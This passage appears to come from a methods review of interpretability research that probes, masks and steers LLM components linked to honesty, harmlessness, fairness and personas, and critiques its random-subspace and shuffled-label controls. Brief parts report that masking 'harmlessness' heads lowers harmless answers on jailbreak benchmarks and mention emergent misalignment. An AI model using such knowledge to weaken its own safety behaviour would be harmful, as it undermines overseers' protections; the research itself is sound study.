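In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed search for value-related parts at a single kind of site. They fitted a linear probe to every attention head of six models, two each from the Llama, Qwen3 and Yi families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The probes covered honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not fairness or privacy. Coherence, complexity and verbosity are closer to qualities of writing than to human values.

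The examples were questions with answers, and the probes read each head at the last token. For honesty, the labels separated true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For harmlessness, the labels separated responses people preferred from those they rejected. The labels for the other four came from human ratings from 0 to 4, excluding the middle ratings.

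In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3 per cent of heads had an accuracy above 0.8 for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness or coherence. More heads did well on complexity and verbosity, which Ma and colleagues attribute to these being surface properties of a text. The best heads for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness were mostly in the middle layers.

To test whether the heads matter, Ma and colleagues took the top 15 per cent for each dimension and multiplied their contributions by a small factor such as 0.001, which almost switches them off. They then did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether each answer had the quality in question. The table gives the share of answers with that quality for Llama-3.1-8B:

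| Dimension | No masking | Random heads | Value heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Harmlessness, MaliciousInstruct | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Harmlessness, JailbreakBench | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Removing honesty heads lowers the honesty result from 0.61 to 0.14, but the control shows that removing random heads accounts for 0.20 of that 0.47 drop. For helpfulness, random heads account for 0.08 of a 0.51 drop.

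In 11 of 42 comparisons across the six models, random masking lowered the score at least as much as value-head masking. Five of these concerned complexity (every model except Qwen3-8B) and four concerned verbosity (every model except the two Qwen3 ones). Ma and colleagues had expected roughly this result for complexity and verbosity, which are surface properties. The other two cases are more problematic because they concern harmlessness on JailbreakBench, in Llama-3.2-3B and Yi-1.5-9B.

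With the random masks repeated over five seeds, the differences were significant for most dimensions, but the test compares the value heads with the average random mask. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random masks averaged 0.346 on JailbreakBench with a standard deviation of 0.097, and masking the value heads gave 0.200 (p = 0.014). That score is only 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so an individual random mask could well do as much damage. The honesty result is stronger, at 3.1 standard deviations.

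The random heads also seem to come from the whole model, while the value heads cluster in the middle layers. Perhaps masking any 150 middle-layer heads would be just as harmful. Matching the number of random heads to the number of value heads in each layer would settle this.

It is also unclear how much of the loss concerns values. An incoherent answer is neither honest nor helpful, and in a printed example of masking harmlessness heads, Qwen3-8B starts to repeat the same sentence about sending a scam e-mail. Ma and colleagues try to rule out general damage by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. In all four models they tested, perplexity was the same to two decimal places with and without masking, for random heads as well as value heads. This is hard to believe, because the masks remove 15 per cent of the heads and, in the random case, a third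 of the honest answers. The masks may not have been active during that measurement.

Ma and colleagues also masked far more heads than the 3 per cent behind the claim of sparsity. They masked 15 per cent, or about 173 of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads, while fewer than 35 passed 0.8 on honesty. Of the 173 masked heads, 116 were also in the top 15 per cent for harmlessness, whereas two random selections of that size would share about 26. Within the shared heads, the directions for the two values were close to perpendicular on average, so these heads may carry a separate signal for each value. Still, this overlap conflicts with the assumption, in the study's mathematical argument for combining values, that most heads serve only one value.

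The ranking of heads can depend heavily on the labels. When Ma and colleagues compared only responses rated 4 with those rated 0, the new ranking for coherence in Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.24 with the original. Masking the newly chosen heads raised coherence from 0.79 to 0.85, whereas masking the original ones had cut it to 0.22. For helpfulness, the two rankings mostly agreed.

Steering each head with its own difference in means had smaller effects. Honesty rose from 0.61 to 0.64 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.62 to 0.69 in Yi-1.5-9B.

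### Editing neurons in the middle layers

*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the residual stream and works back to neurons. It uses ConVA's matched pairs for Schwartz's ten values, so fairness and privacy are again missing. For each value, a probe is trained at each layer on 70 pairs and validated on 30, and the layer is kept only if the probe is at least 95 per cent accurate. The validation pairs contain only 60 texts, so one extra mistake can decide whether a layer qualifies.

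Yang and colleagues edited layers 11 to 26 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9 to 24 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 11 to 30 of Llama-2-13B-Chat. They excluded the early layers because probes did poorly there. They excluded the final layers because interventions there made the text less fluent, so the upper limit is not evidence that the values become harder to read in those layers.

Within the window, they select the 3 per cent of neurons (4 per cent in a few cases) whose output vectors are most closely aligned with the probe's weights, in either direction. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 430 neurons in each of 16 layers. They then change each selected neuron's activation m to

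m × (1 + sign(m) × sign(s) × β)

where s is the cosine similarity between the neuron's output vector and the probe's weights, and β is usually 0.9. A neuron with m = 2 goes up to 3.8 if it supports the value and down to 0.2 if it opposes it.

For achievement, the share of answers favouring the value rose from 6 to 52 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for ConVA's steering vector. Editing the same number of random neurons barely changed the share, but this is a weak control. The edit adds β|m| × sign(s) times the neuron's output vector to the stream, which always moves the stream towards the probe's direction by an amount proportional to |s|. Random neurons have an |s| near zero, so editing them barely moves the stream in that direction. The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects the answers, but weaker evidence that the model computes the value in these neurons.

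Yang and colleagues also measured leakage, meaning how much steering towards one value raises the others. They divided the rise in each non-target value by the rise the same method produces when targeting that value. The average was 0.67 for ConVA and 0.40 for the neuron edits. Part of the improvement may come from a larger denominator, since the neuron edits raise their target values more.

### Personas in the final third

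Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, reached a different conclusion about depth. They studied 14 personas: five personality traits, five ethical theories such as utilitarianism, and four political positions. For each persona, they had 300 statements that such a person would agree with and 300 that they would not. They ran the statements through three instruction-tuned models, each with 32 layers, and recorded the residual stream at the last token.

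Cintas and colleagues reduced the activations with PCA and measured how far apart the two groups of statements were at each layer, instead of training a classifier. The distance between the groups' centres was largest in layers 20 to 31, and the researchers conclude that large differences appear only in the final third of the model.

Distance depends on scale, however, and activations in the stream tend to grow with depth. The silhouette score avoids this problem by comparing each statement's distance from its own group with its distance from the other, so that 1 means clear separation and 0 means overlap. In Llama-3-8B the two measures agree, but in Mistral-7B they don't:

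| Agreeableness | Distance, layer 1 | Distance, layer 31 | Silhouette, layer 1 | Silhouette, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.40 | 27.57 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.11 | 5.40 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The same reversal occurs for all 14 personas in Mistral-7B. In Granite-7B, the third model, the distance at layer 31 is between 15 and 19 for nine personas and between 2,000 and 28,000 for the other five. The larger distances are more likely to come from a few extreme activations than from the model representing virtue ethics a thousand times more clearly than deontology.

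A separate check favours the late layers of Llama-3-8B over the earliest ones. Cintas and colleagues searched for sets of coordinates that took unusual values on statements matching a personality trait, then used those coordinates to identify the statements. On three traits, the coordinates from layer 1 recovered about a quarter of the matching statements, while those from layer 31 recovered at least 95 per cent. The comparison does not include the middle layers.

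At layer 31, the five ethical theories shared 719 of the 4,096 coordinates selected in this way, and the four political positions shared 386. Cintas and colleagues take this to mean that political views have more distinct locations. But these are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, so the counts are weak evidence about location.

Yang and colleagues studied the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct model, and their window overlaps with the final third only in layers 20 to 26. The two results are still compatible. If a probe becomes accurate at layer 11 and the information stays in the residual stream, the probe can remain accurate to the last layer while the distance between the groups keeps growing. Selecting layers by 95 per cent accuracy would then give layer 11 onwards, while selecting by greatest distance would give the last layers. Ma and colleagues' preference for the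 middle layers is based on individual heads, which show what a layer adds, so it need not match either result.

Studies agree more that the earliest layers are a poor place to look. This fits earlier results, in which Li and colleagues' bias detector was most accurate in the middle layers and Wang and colleagues' privacy probes did better in the upper ones. These results don't support a general rule that values are in the middle of a model.

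### Fixing the layer before the test

A sweep also creates a statistical problem if the researcher reports the best score in the table. Suppose 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and each gets its own test of 200 texts. Chance variation has a standard deviation of about 0.028, so the best of the 32 will score about 0.86 on average. In a real sweep, neighbouring layers make similar mistakes on the same texts, which makes the excess smaller. With heads it can be worse because there are so many. If all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B were guessing, and guessing independently, the best would score about 0.62 on 200 balanced texts. (A comparison with random subspaces has to allow for the number of cells searched as well.)

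Ma and colleagues rank their heads by accuracy on the test set. For every dimension except harmlessness, they then use the same test questions to measure the effect of masking. The ranking may therefore partly reflect quirks of those questions, and the masking results could be somewhat weaker on new ones.

The usual remedy is to choose the layer on validation texts and use the test texts only once. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, also register their choices in advance. They study how Gemma 4 12B, an instruction-tuned model, judges the motives of a doctor who finds out that a colleague is billing an insurer for services nobody provided. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it. The four motives are duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm, so the study covers motive attribution, not fairness or privacy.

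The procedure went as follows:

1. Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events in four versions each, which differ only in the sentence giving the person's motive, and trained one probe per motive on them.
2. In a pilot, they read the residual stream at every third layer, just before the model gave its rating, and selected layers that passed a set of checks.
3. They fixed those layers, the rule for deciding between hypotheses and the grounds for excluding data.
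4. They ran the main study on new simulated respondents, 200 for each version of the story.

Every selected layer passed the checks again, and the differences between the probes' readings and the model's ratings were within 0.02 of the pilot's. Both are scaled so that texts stating the motive score 1 and texts stating its opposite score 0. When the doctor reported the fraud internally, the probe's reading for duty was 0.69 and the model's rating was 1.18. The reading and rating for intent to harm didn't differ significantly. Wu and Shi had already fixed the layers, so they couldn't have obtained this contrast by picking the layers that showed it best in the new data.

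The results closely matched the pilot, but the new respondents were only new personas in the prompt. The story and the probes' training events stayed the same, so a layer that suited this story by accident would probably have passed both times. A fairness study could reduce this risk by using hiring stories in the pilot, registering the layers, the probe and its penalty, and then running the final test on a different kind of story.

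## Testing against random subspaces

Suppose a researcher fixes the layer in advance and finds a rank-4 subspace there that separates fair from unfair texts with an accuracy of 0.80. If almost any four directions in that layer would score 0.75, the result should be compared with 0.75 rather than with 0.50, the chance accuracy for a balanced yes/no label. The random-subspace baseline measures the accuracy of a subspace chosen without any knowledge of fairness.

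The procedure takes four steps:

1. Fill a d-by-k matrix with independent draws from a standard normal distribution, where d is the width of the site and k is the rank of the learned subspace.
2. Orthonormalise the columns, so that each has length 1 and all are perpendicular. A QR decomposition, a standard matrix routine, does this. If Q is the result, the projection onto the random subspace is P = QQᵀ.
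3. Repeat the whole measurement with Q in place of the learned basis. For a probe, this includes refitting the weights and choosing the penalty again.
4. Do this with many fresh matrices and compare the learned subspace with the full distribution of results.

Vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution are equally likely to point in any direction, so every k-dimensional subspace is equally likely. Researchers use random subspaces as a baseline for a probe's accuracy, the overlap between two subspaces, or the effect of an intervention such as ablation. The results typical of a random subspace differ between these uses.

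### What a random subspace can decode

Suppose a residual stream has d = 4,096, and the fair and unfair texts each scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the two averages are 8 apart, the best classifier puts its threshold halfway between them, 4 standard deviations from each, and almost never makes a mistake.

Now project everything onto a random rank-k subspace. In a random orthonormal basis for the whole space, the 4,096 squared coordinates of the difference between the averages add up to 8² = 64. No coordinate is special, so each is 64/4,096 on average. The subspace keeps k of them, which is a fraction k/d of the squared length, and the typical distance between the averages becomes 8√(k/d). The scatter is still 1 in each remaining direction. The threshold is therefore 4√(k/d) standard deviations from each average, and

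expected accuracy ≈ Φ(4√(k/d))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x.

| Rank k | Fraction kept, k/d | Distance between averages | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/1,024 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 1/64 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1,024 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.98 |

A random rank-1,024 subspace reaches 0.98 accuracy here even if the model represents fairness along a single line. So a learned subspace of that rank with the same score would be no evidence that the researcher had located anything. At rank 4, about nine in ten random subspaces would have a true accuracy between 0.52 and 0.58, so a learned subspace that scored 0.80 would be impressive.

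The width of the site matters as much as the rank. In a single attention head with 128 coordinates and the same distance of 8, a random rank-4 subspace keeps 1/32 of the squared length, and its expected accuracy is 0.76. Comparing sites therefore requires a separate baseline for each.

These figures assume the best possible classifier, and one fitted on a few hundred texts would do worse, especially at rank 1,024. They also assume equal noise in all directions, which real activations don't have. The formula is useful for planning, but the baseline has to be measured on real activations.

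### Overlap between subspaces

A researcher may also want to know whether two subspaces are the same, for example one learned from stories about hiring and another from stories about grading. Their principal angles measure this. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on up to k angles. If A and B are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of AᵀB. Overlap is the mean of their squares:

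overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ_k) / k

This measure is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. It equals the average fraction of squared length that the basis directions of one subspace keep when projected onto the other, so its expected value for two random subspaces of equal rank k is again k/d.

The floor and a wall of a room share one direction and are perpendicular in the other, so their overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Two random planes in three dimensions have an average overlap of 2/3, so 0.5 is below chance. For two random rank-2 subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional stream, the average is only 0.0005.

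Papers report overlap on different scales, and each scale needs its own baseline. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses the average principal angle, and random low-rank subspaces of a stream with about 4,000 dimensions gave about 88.7 degrees. The squared cosine of 85 degrees is about 15 times that of 88.7 degrees, even though both angles look nearly perpendicular. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, average the cosines without squaring them. For rank 8 in 128 dimensions they report a random baseline of 0.211, whereas the expected mean squared cosine is 8/128 = 0.0625.

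Their experiment also shows that two subspaces can overlap heavily even when the directions within them differ. They trained small transformers to do arithmetic in two invented languages that shared no tokens. In models that had learned only addition, the small subspaces holding the answers in the two languages had an overlap of 0.944 on their scale, but the directions for the same number had an average cosine similarity of 0.015, which is close to perpendicular. Stories about hiring and grading could likewise give almost the same subspace but different directions for "unfair", and a probe trained on one set of stories would then fail on the other.

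### Why a random subspace can be too easy to beat

Activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose 16 of 4,096 perpendicular directions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1. The total variance is 5,680, and removing a random rank-2 subspace removes 2/4,096 of it on average, or about 2.8. Removing two of the 16 high-variance directions removes 200, about 72 times as much. If this disrupts the model more than removing a random subspace does, it may be only because it deletes more of the activation.

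Learned subspaces often come from high-variance directions, because methods such as PCA select them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies how narrow fine-tuning can lead to broadly bad behaviour, acknowledges this problem in its own control. The random subspace had the same rank k as the learned one and was removed at the same three layers, but it carried only about k/d of the residual stream's squared length (d = 5,120), while the learned one carried much more. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing that particular subspace from the effect of removing any subspace the model uses heavily.

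Removing a random subspace can also break the model if the subspace has high rank. In Nguyen and Tan's study, Gemma rejected every applicant after the removal of random subspaces that had 500 of 2,048 dimensions. Each would have held about a quarter of the activation's squared length, so a breakdown isn't surprising.

Overlap has the same weakness as ablation. If most of the variation at a layer lies in 100 dimensions, two unrelated rank-2 subspaces within those dimensions will have an expected overlap of 2/100 = 0.02. That is 41 times the expected overlap for two unrelated rank-2 subspaces in the full 4,096 dimensions.

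Experiments on GPT-2 suggest that both the variance along a direction and the model's sensitivity to it matter. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports more evidence that pushing an activation towards another real activation changes the output more than pushing it in a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) therefore proposes more realistic baselines, such as the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial activations drawn with the same covariance as real ones.

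A random baseline could also make a learned direction look worse than it is. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) studies autoencoder latents that are meant to suppress memorised personal data. In some cases, a random direction disturbed the model's predictions more than the selected latent did. A uniformly random direction points almost entirely away from the region where activations normally lie, so it might damage predictions for reasons unrelated to personal data. To check this, the researchers swapped in the decoder directions of 20 other latents from the same dictionary, with the same strength at each token. Because the bias from a random baseline can go either way, a researcher can't assume that it favours caution.

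### Stricter controls

Other controls keep more of the original experiment fixed, and each excludes a different alternative explanation.

| Control | What stays the same | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random subspace | Rank, width and site | Any k directions would do |
| Norm-matched direction | Length of the vector added or removed | Any push of this size would do |
| Variance-matched subspace | Share of the activation's variance | Removing this much of the activation would do |
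| Other-concept subspace | Method, rank and number of examples | Any direction the model has learned would do |
| Shuffled labels | Texts, method and any search over layers | The fitting procedure finds such results in noise |
| Control task | Texts and type of probe, with arbitrary labels that the probe can learn | The probe is memorising words |
| Random neurons or latents | Number of units and basis | Any k units would do |

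For steering, a random vector can be rescaled to match the length of the learned one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also matches the effect on the output. It measures how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It then adjusts the strength of a random direction until its divergence is within 10 per cent of a target set by the learned direction's effect. Because both directions then disturb the model about equally, the comparison tests whether the learned direction moves answers the intended way. The random directions had almost no average effect on the target behaviour, while the learned directions still had a clear effect.

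Random controls can match variance in several ways. *SteerCheck* (2026) draws random directions inside the space of the top eight principal components. One could also draw many random subspaces from a distribution with the activations' covariance and keep those that remove about as much variance as the learned one. For a learned fairness subspace, this control would show whether the subspace matters beyond the variance it removes. It wouldn't show that the subspace concerns fairness, because the subspace might instead track tone or sentence length.

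An other-concept control helps with this. A researcher could learn a rank-3 subspace from the same stories with labels for tense or formality, then compare its effect on the model's fairness verdicts with that of the fairness subspace. The choice of the other concept determines how demanding the test is. (A comparison with privacy or harm is harder to pass than one with tense, and it bears on whether the feature is specific to one value.)

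Random neurons and latents are often the weakest controls, because most latents are inactive on most texts and setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. Random attention heads, which Ma and colleagues used, do at least all contribute to the residual stream.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels keeps the texts and the whole fitting procedure but breaks the link with fairness. With contrast pairs, the researcher flips a coin for each pair and swaps the fair and unfair labels if it lands heads, so that the two halves still match in topic. For a difference in means this amounts to

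v = (ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + ε_n d_n) / n

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and each ε is 1 or −1 at random. *SteerCheck* uses this control alongside its isotropic and principal-component ones. Its plan, registered before the experiment, named this one as the strongest of the three.

*SteerCheck* warns that the shuffled direction can still be related to the real one. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference consists of a shared part of length 10 and an unrelated part of about the same length. The average of 100 random signs is typically about 0.1 in absolute size, so a shuffled direction retains about 1 unit of the shared part. The unrelated parts also average out to about 1 unit. The result is only about 1.4 long, but it lies about 45 degrees from the line of the real direction. Rescaling it to full length would produce a control that pushes quite hard forwards or backwards along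 the real direction. This widens the control distribution and makes a real effect harder to detect.

For probes, shuffled labels have a different limitation. If the labels are pure noise, no probe can predict them on held-out texts, however well it memorises. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), use arbitrary labels that carry over to new texts. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives an example in which each distinct word gets one random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. If "walk" counts as an adjective in training, it still counts as one in the test. A probe can then do well by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

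A version of this check for fairness could give each basis for a decision, such as "test score", "surname", "age" or "height", a random label and use that label in every story containing the phrase. If a probe learned the random labels as well as the real ones, its score on the real ones could come from memorising phrases. The check works only when the same phrases appear in both the training and test sets, so it complements a test on unseen phrases.

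*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a shortcut other than vocabulary. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from the model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning produces the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate there. All 50 probes did better with the real labels than with the control labels, with an average gain in AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A fairness study could shuffle labels within each theme, such as hiring or grading, if unfair examples are more common in some themes.

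*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to selectivity. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. Control tasks are based on the assumption that the representation can't contain the random labels, so success must come from the probe. But activations usually identify the current word, and the random label depends only on the word, so a probe may be unselective because it is good at extracting information that is really there. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to check for memorisation, but it doesn't prove that the real result is spurious.

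Interventions need similar checks when the method trains a subspace to change the output, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. A trained subspace may outperform a random one only because it was trained. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of interventions on grammatical tasks, cites an earlier finding that a variant of DAS had substantial effects even in a randomly initialised model, where there was no mechanism to find. It therefore trains DAS a second time with the correct next words replaced by the arbitrary tokens "dog" and "give", and subtracts the effect on this control task from the original effect. A DAS study of fairness could do the same by training the subspace to switch the model between two words unrelated to the verdict.

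### Rank-2 subspaces and 15 random draws

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) use the random-subspace baseline unusually clearly. Their main experiment is about whether instruction-tuned models decline or accept five categories of request, so it does not cover fairness or privacy. For each category and layer, they learned a rank-2 subspace from differences between paired activations, then removed it and measured the average change in the log-probability margin between the two responses.

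For the baseline, they drew Gaussian matrices, took the QR decomposition and repeated the removal. Three seeds for each of five categories gave 15 random subspaces per layer. The table averages the absolute changes over the last 12 layers:

| Model | Same category | Other categories | Random subspaces | Same ÷ random | Same ÷ other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 | 319 | 1.09 |
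| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 | 198 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 | 147 | 1.04 |

"Same category" means that the removed subspace and the test requests belong to one category. The paper is inconsistent about the advantage over random subspaces, giving 147 to 319 times in the main text but 24 to 319 times in an appendix passage. The ratio varies more across individual layers, from 11 to 366 for Mistral-7B.

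The random subspaces match the learned ones only in rank and width. Each removes about 2/4,096 of the squared length of an activation in Llama-3-8B. The learned subspaces probably remove far more, because they come from the directions in which the paired differences vary most. An activation with 4,096 coordinates is √(4,096/2) ≈ 45 times as long as its typical projection onto a random rank-2 subspace. If the change in output were proportional to the length removed, size alone could therefore give a learned subspace at most a 45-fold advantage, even if it contained the entire activation. The average advantages in the table are well above that, so direction probably matters too. However, the output doesn't have to change in proportion to the length removed, and in some of Mistral-7B's layers the advantage is small enough for size to explain. A control using random subspaces that remove as much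 variance as the learned ones would settle whether direction matters.

The comparison with other categories gives a very different picture. Each learned subspace affected its own category hundreds of times as much as a random subspace did, but only 4 to 9 per cent more than subspaces learned for other categories. The largest effect on another category was, on average, slightly greater than the effect on the subspace's own. Both comparisons use the same measurements. The random baseline shows that the subspaces matter to the model's decision, while the other-category control shows that they are hardly specific to their categories. Sharma and colleagues reach the same conclusion about specificity. (The five categories are closely related, so a large shared effect isn't surprising.)

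The overlap results follow the same pattern. After removing two directions associated with the decision itself, Sharma and colleagues found average overlaps between categories of 0.667, 0.266 and 0.332 in the three models, in the order of the table. Random subspaces had overlaps of 0.0005 or 0.0006, matching the expected value of k/d.

They also refitted the subspaces on resampled examples at the eighth layer from the output and found overlaps of 0.686, 0.402 and 0.331. These are at least 700 times the random value, which they take as evidence of stability. But for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a subspace resembles its refitted version about as much as it resembles the subspace for another category. The layers don't match exactly, but the comparison suggests that the category subspaces are much less well defined than the random baseline implies.

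### Cultural latents and in-context tasks

Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) use random latents as their control in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Their questions cover 14 cultures and come partly from the World Values Survey, so the topic is closer to human values than most of the work in this section. Many of the questions, though, are about everyday facts such as popular sports. They look for latents that respond more to one culture than to the others, and more when a prompt names the culture than when it doesn't.

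When Zou and colleagues removed the top ten latents at layer 23 of Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from about 0.57 to 0.31. (The example they print has four options, so guessing would give 0.25.) Removing ten random latents made little difference at any layer. They conclude that cultural knowledge passes through a narrow bottleneck around layer 23.

The drop is large, but the control is weak. The random latents match the cultural ones only in number, and Zou and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that randomly selected latents have activations close to zero. Setting such latents to zero leaves the computation almost unchanged, whereas the cultural latents are the most active ones. Removing ten equally active latents that respond to something else, such as the question format, would show whether culture has anything to do with the result. Accuracy on cultural questions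 would also fall if the ten cultural latents were necessary for answering any multiple-choice question, which a test on arithmetic or grammar questions could detect.

The strongest same-rank comparison comes from a task without moral content. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and a new query. They learned a subspace of up to 73 dimensions at layer 30 from how activations varied with the expected output. They then patched only the part of the activation inside this subspace from a prompt for one relation into a prompt for another. If the subspace encodes the task, the answer should switch to match the patched-in relation.

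| Subspace used for the patch | Answers that switched (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Learned | 58.8 |
| Random, same rank | 2.3 |
| Learned from an unrelated task, same rank | 3.3 |

The unrelated-task subspace is much better evidence than the random one because the model uses its directions for something. In Tang and colleagues' tests on prompts with scrambled examples, patching the 73 learned dimensions from an intact prompt recovered 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy, while patching the other 4,023 dimensions recovered none. The number of dimensions patched therefore can't alone explain the result.

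It is less certain what the subspace represents. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and Tang and colleagues used the expected outputs to find the subspace, so it may partly contain the answers rather than the rule for producing them. A fairness study with this design would need the same caution, because patching a late layer could transfer the word the model is about to output ("fair" or "unfair") without transferring any judgment of the manager.

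### How many draws

Suppose a researcher draws N random subspaces and m of them do at least as well as the learned one. The p-value, the probability of a result this good if the learned subspace were just another random one, is

p = (m + 1) / (N + 1)

The extra 1 counts the learned subspace itself. If it is no different from the random ones, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. With 20 draws, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, however large the effect is. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses 20 directions for each kind of control, so its rank tests can only just pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Sharma and colleagues use 15 draws per layer, which gives a minimum p-value of 1/16, or about 0.063, although pooling the layers adds more draws. A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 draws.

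A researcher can get smaller p-values from a few draws by assuming that the random results are normally distributed, but five or ten draws give very little information about the tails. The size of a ratio such as 319 also depends heavily on a denominator close to zero. Reporting the learned result with the average, spread and maximum of the random ones avoids both problems.

Each draw from the baseline distribution requires a new random subspace. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used one random subspace in three training runs. The three runs show how much training varies, but they provide only one baseline draw, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/2.

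The examples also add uncertainty. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering with five length-matched random vectors. In its original answer format, the choice of random vector made little difference to the average standardised effect, which stayed between 4.84 and 5.06. Resampling whole groups of related examples instead of single pairs widened the confidence intervals by 9 to 30 per cent in the three main analyses, but changed none of the 63 conclusions about whether an effect differed from zero. A fairness study could resample by scenario, using the same groups as for its training and test split.

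### Correcting for a search

In a sweep over 32 layers and 4 sites, it isn't enough to compare the best of the 128 cells with an average random subspace, or with random subspaces at the winning cell only. The random subspaces need to go through the same search:

1. Draw a random subspace of the chosen rank for each of the 128 cells.
2. Run the full measurement in every cell and record only the best result.
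3. Repeat with new subspaces, for example 999 times.
4. Compare the best learned result with these 999 best random results.

For example, suppose we test the rank-4 subspaces, which have an expected accuracy of 0.55, on a separate set of 200 texts for each cell. Differences between subspaces and between test samples give accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.039, so the best of 128 independent cells will score about 0.65 on average. A learned subspace with a best score of 0.63 would be two standard deviations above an average random subspace, but still below the best score from a typical random search.

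The alternative, a Bonferroni correction, is to test each cell separately and divide the threshold by the number of cells. The threshold becomes 0.05/128, or about 0.0004, and reaching it takes at least 2,559 draws per cell. Recording the best result takes less computation and accounts for the tendency of neighbouring layers to succeed or fail together. For shuffled labels, this requires using the same shuffle in all 128 cells. A researcher who chose the cell before the final test needs neither correction.

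Explicit corrections of this kind seem to be rare. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, a study of how models infer a word from its description. They compare learned subspaces with random ones of the same rank when patching and removing activations, and they search for individual attention heads that affect the answer. Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so about 256 would pass an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 even if none had any effect. Xu and colleagues use a permutation test that limits the family-wise error rate, the probability that at least one head passes by chance. The heads that passed were concentrated in layers 17 to 40 when the researchers corrupted the examples in the prompt, and in later layers when they corrupted the query.

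## Whether a probe tracks one value or a general sense of good and bad

Suppose a rank-3 subspace separates the manager who ranks applicants by test score from the one who ranks them by surname better than 999 random subspaces do. The model probably represents something systematic in that subspace, but it may not be fairness. Ranking by surname is also wrong in a general sense, harmful to some applicants and unpleasant to read about. If the prompt asks for a verdict, the model may also be about to write "unfair". A probe that detected any of these instead of fairness would get the same score.

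A few extra texts can help to tell them apart:

| What the probe may detect | Text that tests it | Expected from a fairness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing in general | The manager insulted every applicant in the same words. | Little or no unfairness |
| Harm | A flood destroyed the homes of three applicants. | No unfairness |
| Unpleasant tone | On a freezing, miserable morning, the manager ranked the applicants by test score. | Fair |
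| The coming answer | Either ranking story, followed by "Was this fair?" or "Was this unfair?" | The same score for both questions |

### The cross-value table

Wrongdoing in general is the hardest of these to rule out, because unfairness is a kind of wrongdoing. The usual test is to train one probe per value and apply every probe to every value's held-out data. If the probes are specific, each should do much better on its own value (the diagonal of the resulting table) than on the others.

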